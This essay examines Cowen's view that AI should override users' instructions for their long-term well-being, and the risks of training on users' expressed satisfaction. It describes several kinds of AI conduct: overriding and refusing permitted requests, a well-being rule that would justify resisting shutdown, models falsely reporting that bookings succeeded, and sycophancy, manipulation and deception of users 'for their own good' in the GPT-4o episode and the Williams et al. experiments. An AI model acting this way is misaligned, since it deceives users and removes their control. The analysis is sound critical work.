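Cowen's fourth premise is that well-being comes before an AI's other goals, including those its user sets. He told The Cognitive Revolution that an AI should predict how its decisions will affect a person's well-being next week, next month and next year, and give that more weight than any other objective. "It needs to actually override the objective that you give it," he said. He called long-term optimization for well-being the solution to the alignment problem.

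The Hume Initiative takes a different view in its principle of consent. It considers the people affected by a technology "the best judges of whether its functioning is aligned with their well-being". It also says they should be free to stop using the technology if they decide it no longer benefits them.

The two positions agree about many cases. If someone asks a household robot for dinner, concern for his well-being should stop it from cooking the cat, and he would be glad of that. Refusing to help one person hurt another is not paternalistic either, because it protects someone else. The positions conflict when a person understands the consequences for himself and still wants to go ahead. Under Cowen's rule, an AI assistant asked to order cigarettes for a smoker should refuse if it predicts that smoking will make his life worse. If the smoker is the best judge of his own well-being, the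 assistant should place the order.

The French trial gives Cowen's side some support. People enjoyed conversations that were making them lonelier, and they would have struggled to notice the cause because they couldn't compare that month with the one they would otherwise have had. The Initiative's own demand for experiments implies that people often misjudge how a product affects them.

But an experiment gives an average, and the person making the request may be an exception, or may care more about something else than about their own well-being. A man who gives up sleep and friends to nurse his dying father may be less happy and less healthy by every measure in the Initiative's tables, and still be right to do it. An AI that refused to help him plan the night shifts would be putting its measure of his welfare above his reasons.

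As a compromise, people could consent to the override in advance, as a smoker who wants to quit might ask a friend to hide his cigarettes. The AI could also warn its user and then do as he asks. Both options leave the final decision with the user, unlike Cowen's rule. An AI that ranked well-being above every instruction would have a reason to disobey even a command to shut down if it predicted that its user would be worse off without it. The Initiative's right to stop using a technology would then depend on the AI's prediction.

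## Training on expressions of satisfaction and the risk of manipulation

Cowen would use people's expressions to train an AI as well as to check how a finished product affects them. A company that only records laughter will sometimes misjudge its product. Training requires a more reliable measure, because an AI rewarded for laughter will learn to make people laugh, whether or not they benefit.

### The training loop

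In April 2022, Cowen told Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that a digital assistant could notice its user's frustration and feed that information back into the neural network behind the response. The version he later described to The Cognitive Revolution works in the same way:

1. The model replies to a user.
2. The user reacts, perhaps with a laugh, a sigh or a flat "okay".
3. A second model turns the recorded reaction into a score.
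4. The score becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

If a voice assistant moves the wrong meeting and the user groans, her groan lowers the reward for that reply. She has corrected the assistant without filling in a form or pressing a button.

Companies could build the second model with Hume AI's tool for linking expressions to their own data. One or two hundred customer service calls rated by a manager were enough to train the model. A company could then use the model to score millions of unrated calls and train an AI agent on the scores. Cowen preferred a manager's ratings to the customers' own because customers may be unhappy about things the company can't control. But a manager might give a high rating to a call in which the customer politely gave up on a refund.

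Cowen said the reward could draw on users' reactions over minutes or hours, and over days if they kept using the product. He wanted it to favor answers that leave people satisfied and "advice that makes people have better lives". A user's voice can show within seconds that an answer missed the point, but it may take years to learn whether advice to leave a husband was good.

### Cowen's case against RLHF

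RLHF works in almost the same way, except that it uses raters' choices where Cowen would use users' reactions. He objects that one group of raters cannot stand in for every user. For example, a rater with nothing at stake may prefer a brisk answer that would hurt someone whose mother has just died. Cowen told Brett that a model needs to adapt to each person who uses it, and that explicit ratings alone cannot make it do so.

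He also told The Cognitive Revolution that RLHF "doesn't scale", because every new judgment takes up a rater's time, while users react to AI all day without being asked. This objection is weaker, because the second model in RLHF can learn from a limited set of ratings and then score any number of new answers. Chatbot companies also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. Still, most people rarely rate anything, while a voice assistant can get feedback from the tone of everyone who speaks to it.

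*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out an advantage of using paid raters, which is that the model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users tell a chatbot about themselves, which lets it learn what works on people like them. Raters also have little reason to enjoy a model's praise for a business plan, because the plan isn't theirs.

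### Emotional affordances

In psychology, an affordance is something that an object or situation allows a person to do. A chair, for example, affords sitting. Cowen uses "emotional affordance" for a chance to affect how someone feels, and especially to improve their well-being. A friend's request for help moving house is one such chance, and Cowen thinks an AI should treat its user's requests the same way.

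Cowen hoped that AI could learn most of this from existing recordings of people talking to one another. Hume AI's software converted the expressions in such recordings into tokens, the units in which language models process text, and placed them alongside the words. A language model trained to predict the next token had to learn which remarks tend to come before a laugh and which before an angry tone. Cowen expected that such a model would understand emotional affordances better than any human does, even before anyone used it, and would then keep learning from the people it talked to.

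Recordings of conversations can teach a model a lot about people's immediate reactions but much less about how they fare over the following year, which Cowen most wants it to predict. A model can also use what it learns about reactions to manipulate people. Cowen told TWiT that people who play on emotional affordances are trying either to make you happy or to "get something out of you". An AI could do either, depending on what it is rewarded for.

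### Published results

Contrary Research's company profile, *Hume AI*, describes the company's method, "reinforcement learning from human expression", as adjusting a model's output toward the qualities people prefer in a voice. That is much more modest than learning to give advice that improves lives. The company made a larger claim when it launched EVI in 2024, writing in *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* that EVI learns from users' reactions "by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

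Hume AI does not appear to have published any evidence that this training improved users' well-being. When it evaluated EVI 3, a later version, participants compared their conversations with EVI 3 and with GPT-4o without knowing which was which. The other tests measured how well the model varied its emotional style and understood emotion in speech. A model could do well on all these tests and still give bad advice. Hume AI now also sells a service in which people rate voice clips for qualities such as likability and trustworthiness, so it supplies the explicit ratings that Cowen wanted to move beyond.

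Researchers at MIT and Google tried a simpler form of expression-based training years earlier. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used people's facial expressions to improve a program that drew sketches of subjects such as cats and crabs. Webcams recorded how 28 people reacted to 334 sketches. One neural network learned to predict the reaction from the program's internal representation of a sketch, and another learned to change that representation to improve the predicted reaction. New viewers preferred the resulting sketches 2,843 times and the original program's sketches 1,770 times.

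The method worked even though people's facial expressions were only a rough guide to what they thought of the sketches. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at themselves on the webcam, and one person beamed at a scribble. They also tended to look sadder as they saw more sketches. Jaques and colleagues hoped that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests. Their experiment could not test that, because people can judge a drawing of a cat immediately but often can't judge advice until much later.

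### Three replies to a weak business plan

Rewarding a model when users look satisfied favors any behavior that makes them look satisfied, whether or not it helps them. *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (2024), an essay by a programmer who admired Hume AI's stated values, raised this objection soon after Hume launched EVI. The company had announced that it trained EVI to optimize for positive expressions. The essay objected that this meant "positive expressions, not good outcomes", and that the model might lie or manipulate users to get those expressions.

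Suppose a man describes a weak plan for a restaurant to a voice assistant. The assistant could explain what is wrong with the plan, tell him it is brilliant, or frighten him with talk of bankruptcy and then comfort him at length. The numbers below are invented. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the change in his well-being after a month.

| Reply | Minutes of use | Satisfaction shown now | Well-being a month later |
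|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 5 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Flattering | 12 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Alarming, then soothing | 30 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

A system rewarded for minutes of use will learn to alarm and soothe the user. One rewarded for immediate satisfaction will flatter him, and only a reward for later well-being favors the candid reply. In this example, rewarding expressions of satisfaction instead of engagement helps somewhat, because flattery harms the user less than the alarming reply does, but he is still worse off than before he asked.

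A developer could combine the last two columns, giving weight *w* to satisfaction now and 1 − *w* to later well-being:

reward = *w* × satisfaction now + (1 − *w*) × later well-being

The candid reply then earns 0.4 − 0.1*w*, and the flattering one earns 1.2*w* − 0.3. The two are equal when *w* is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.54, and the flattering reply earns more at any higher weight. The alarming reply never earns the most, because the flattering one scores higher on both measures. With real users, nobody knows the numbers in the last column beforehand, so a developer cannot calculate a safe weight.

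### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI upset a similar balance in April 2025, with ratings instead of expressions, when it updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

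The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it did well on most of the company's evaluations and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test, a method the Hume Initiative also recommends, missed the problem because it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve.

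In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Cowen recommends something similar. But people can be satisfied for years with a product that harms them, as the Hume Initiative's example of tobacco shows.

### Experiments on training with user feedback

Williams and colleagues tested how training on users' ratings changes a model's behavior. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users.

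In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

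The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A model that also received audio of users' voices would have more hints.

A test of average well-being could miss harm this concentrated. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to 10,000 people each, and one version lowers the well-being of 2 percent of its users by a full standard deviation. The average for that version falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.014. To find the harm, the company would have to look separately at the users who did worst.

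Adding standard safety examples did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but with the filter, the booking chatbot went from lying about bookings to talking people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change in the retrained models.

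These results concern ratings, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The experiments show that a model can learn to exploit such users, but not how common they are among real people. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough for a model to learn this behavior.

Neither this work nor the GPT-4o episode shows what happens when the reward comes from voices or faces. Training on expressions could reward flattery more than training on ratings does. A man may groan when he hears that his restaurant will fail, then give the answer a thumbs-up after a minute's thought. But his voice may also reveal that he is tired of compliments he would be too polite to rate badly.

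Two studies from 2026 suggest further risks. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), from Oxford, found that chatbots with a warm tone are more likely to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. Most models dismiss the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one may treat it as plausible. The researchers trained for warmth directly rather than using people's reactions as the reward. But if users respond well to a warm voice, expression-based training would tend to make models warmer, and they could become less accurate even if no one rewarded false answers.

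The other study, published in *Science* by Stanford researchers, is titled "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence", according to HumanXAI's *The Sycophancy Problem* (2026). Dependence would be especially hard to detect from expressions, since people who depend on a chatbot may sound pleased to talk to it.

### Longer horizons and more measures

Cowen knows about the danger. In October 2025, one of TWiT's hosts asked him whether sycophancy came from training AI to please people, and he answered that it is "a byproduct of optimizing for signals that are too shallow". He said Hume AI was trying to add depth to those signals, and he hoped this would solve the problem. He gave a similar answer about people who fall in love with chatbots and withdraw from others. He said they would be worse off in the long run, so an AI trained on long-term well-being would encourage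 them to form relationships with people.

In the restaurant example, this amounts to reducing *w*, which works as long as the numbers in the last column are right. Using several measures helps for the same reason. Flattery may raise a man's satisfaction and mood for a week, but it is less likely to improve his sleep once the restaurant is losing money.

#### Scarce data

Cowen concedes that long-term data are hard to collect and that it would take years to know whether a model improves people's lives. Even with those data, it is hard to tell which replies caused any improvement. Someone who receives 20 replies a day will have received about 600 after a month, and other events in their life may also have affected their well-being.

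Hume AI's substitute is to have other people listen to conversations, with permission and under controlled conditions, and judge whether they were good for the user. Cowen told TWiT that people are "pretty good at that", and that listeners usually disapprove when someone is falling in love with a bot. This is a sensible check because the listener isn't being flattered, but it relies again on human raters, whose limits Cowen had criticized. The listeners also hear only the conversation, so they might well have approved of the pleasant chats that left people lonelier in the French trial.

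#### Predictions as rewards

Cowen's other answer is to have a model predict well-being, so that developers don't have to wait to measure it. But a prediction is also a proxy, and training will exploit its mistakes. Suppose *w* is 0.3, so that most of the weight is on later well-being. With accurate predictions, the candid reply earns 0.37 and flattery earns 0.06. If the predictor wrongly expects flattery to change the man's well-being by +0.15 instead of −0.3, flattery earns 0.375, more than the candid reply. The developer would see the well-being score rise while users' lives got worse.

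A developer might catch such mistakes by following the Hume Initiative's advice to add occasional self-reports. The developer would have to keep checking, because a predictor that was accurate for last year's replies may be wrong about the new ones that training produces.

#### Changing what people want

Even with accurate long-term data, an AI could raise people's satisfaction by lowering their ambitions. A man who dreams of becoming a novelist will probably face years of rejection. An AI rewarded for his satisfaction over the next decade could help him write better, or it could gradually talk him out of the ambition. Talking him out of it may be the more reliable way to earn the reward, and he might sincerely report that he was happy with his life. Adding more measures might not reveal the problem. For example, the Initiative counts progress toward goals as a sign of well-being, but people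 reach modest goals more easily.

Williams and colleagues built a simple version of this incentive. Users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this setting was unrealistic. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve. However, harmful behavior did not increase significantly when they extended training from one or two steps to as many as ten. They attribute this to unstable training, but the added danger of longer horizons is still mostly theoretical.

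#### Manipulation for someone's own good

Another TWiT host told Cowen that reading people's emotions to satisfy them is manipulation, even if the purpose is noble. Cowen replied that manipulation differs from personalization only in its end goal, and that nobody would accuse someone who wanted to make them happy of manipulating them.

People do accuse others of manipulation even when they mean well. A mother who pretends to be ill so that her son will turn down a dangerous job may want only what is best for him, but he will still feel manipulated when he finds out, because she gave him a false belief instead of a reason. Cowen's definition would allow an AI to deceive its users in the same way whenever it predicted that they would be better off.

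Williams and colleagues let some of their retrained models write out their reasoning before replying to users. The models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and often proposed deceiving users for the users' own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so a developer can't rely on it to learn what the model is aiming for. A developer can more easily check the reply itself for false statements and missing warnings.
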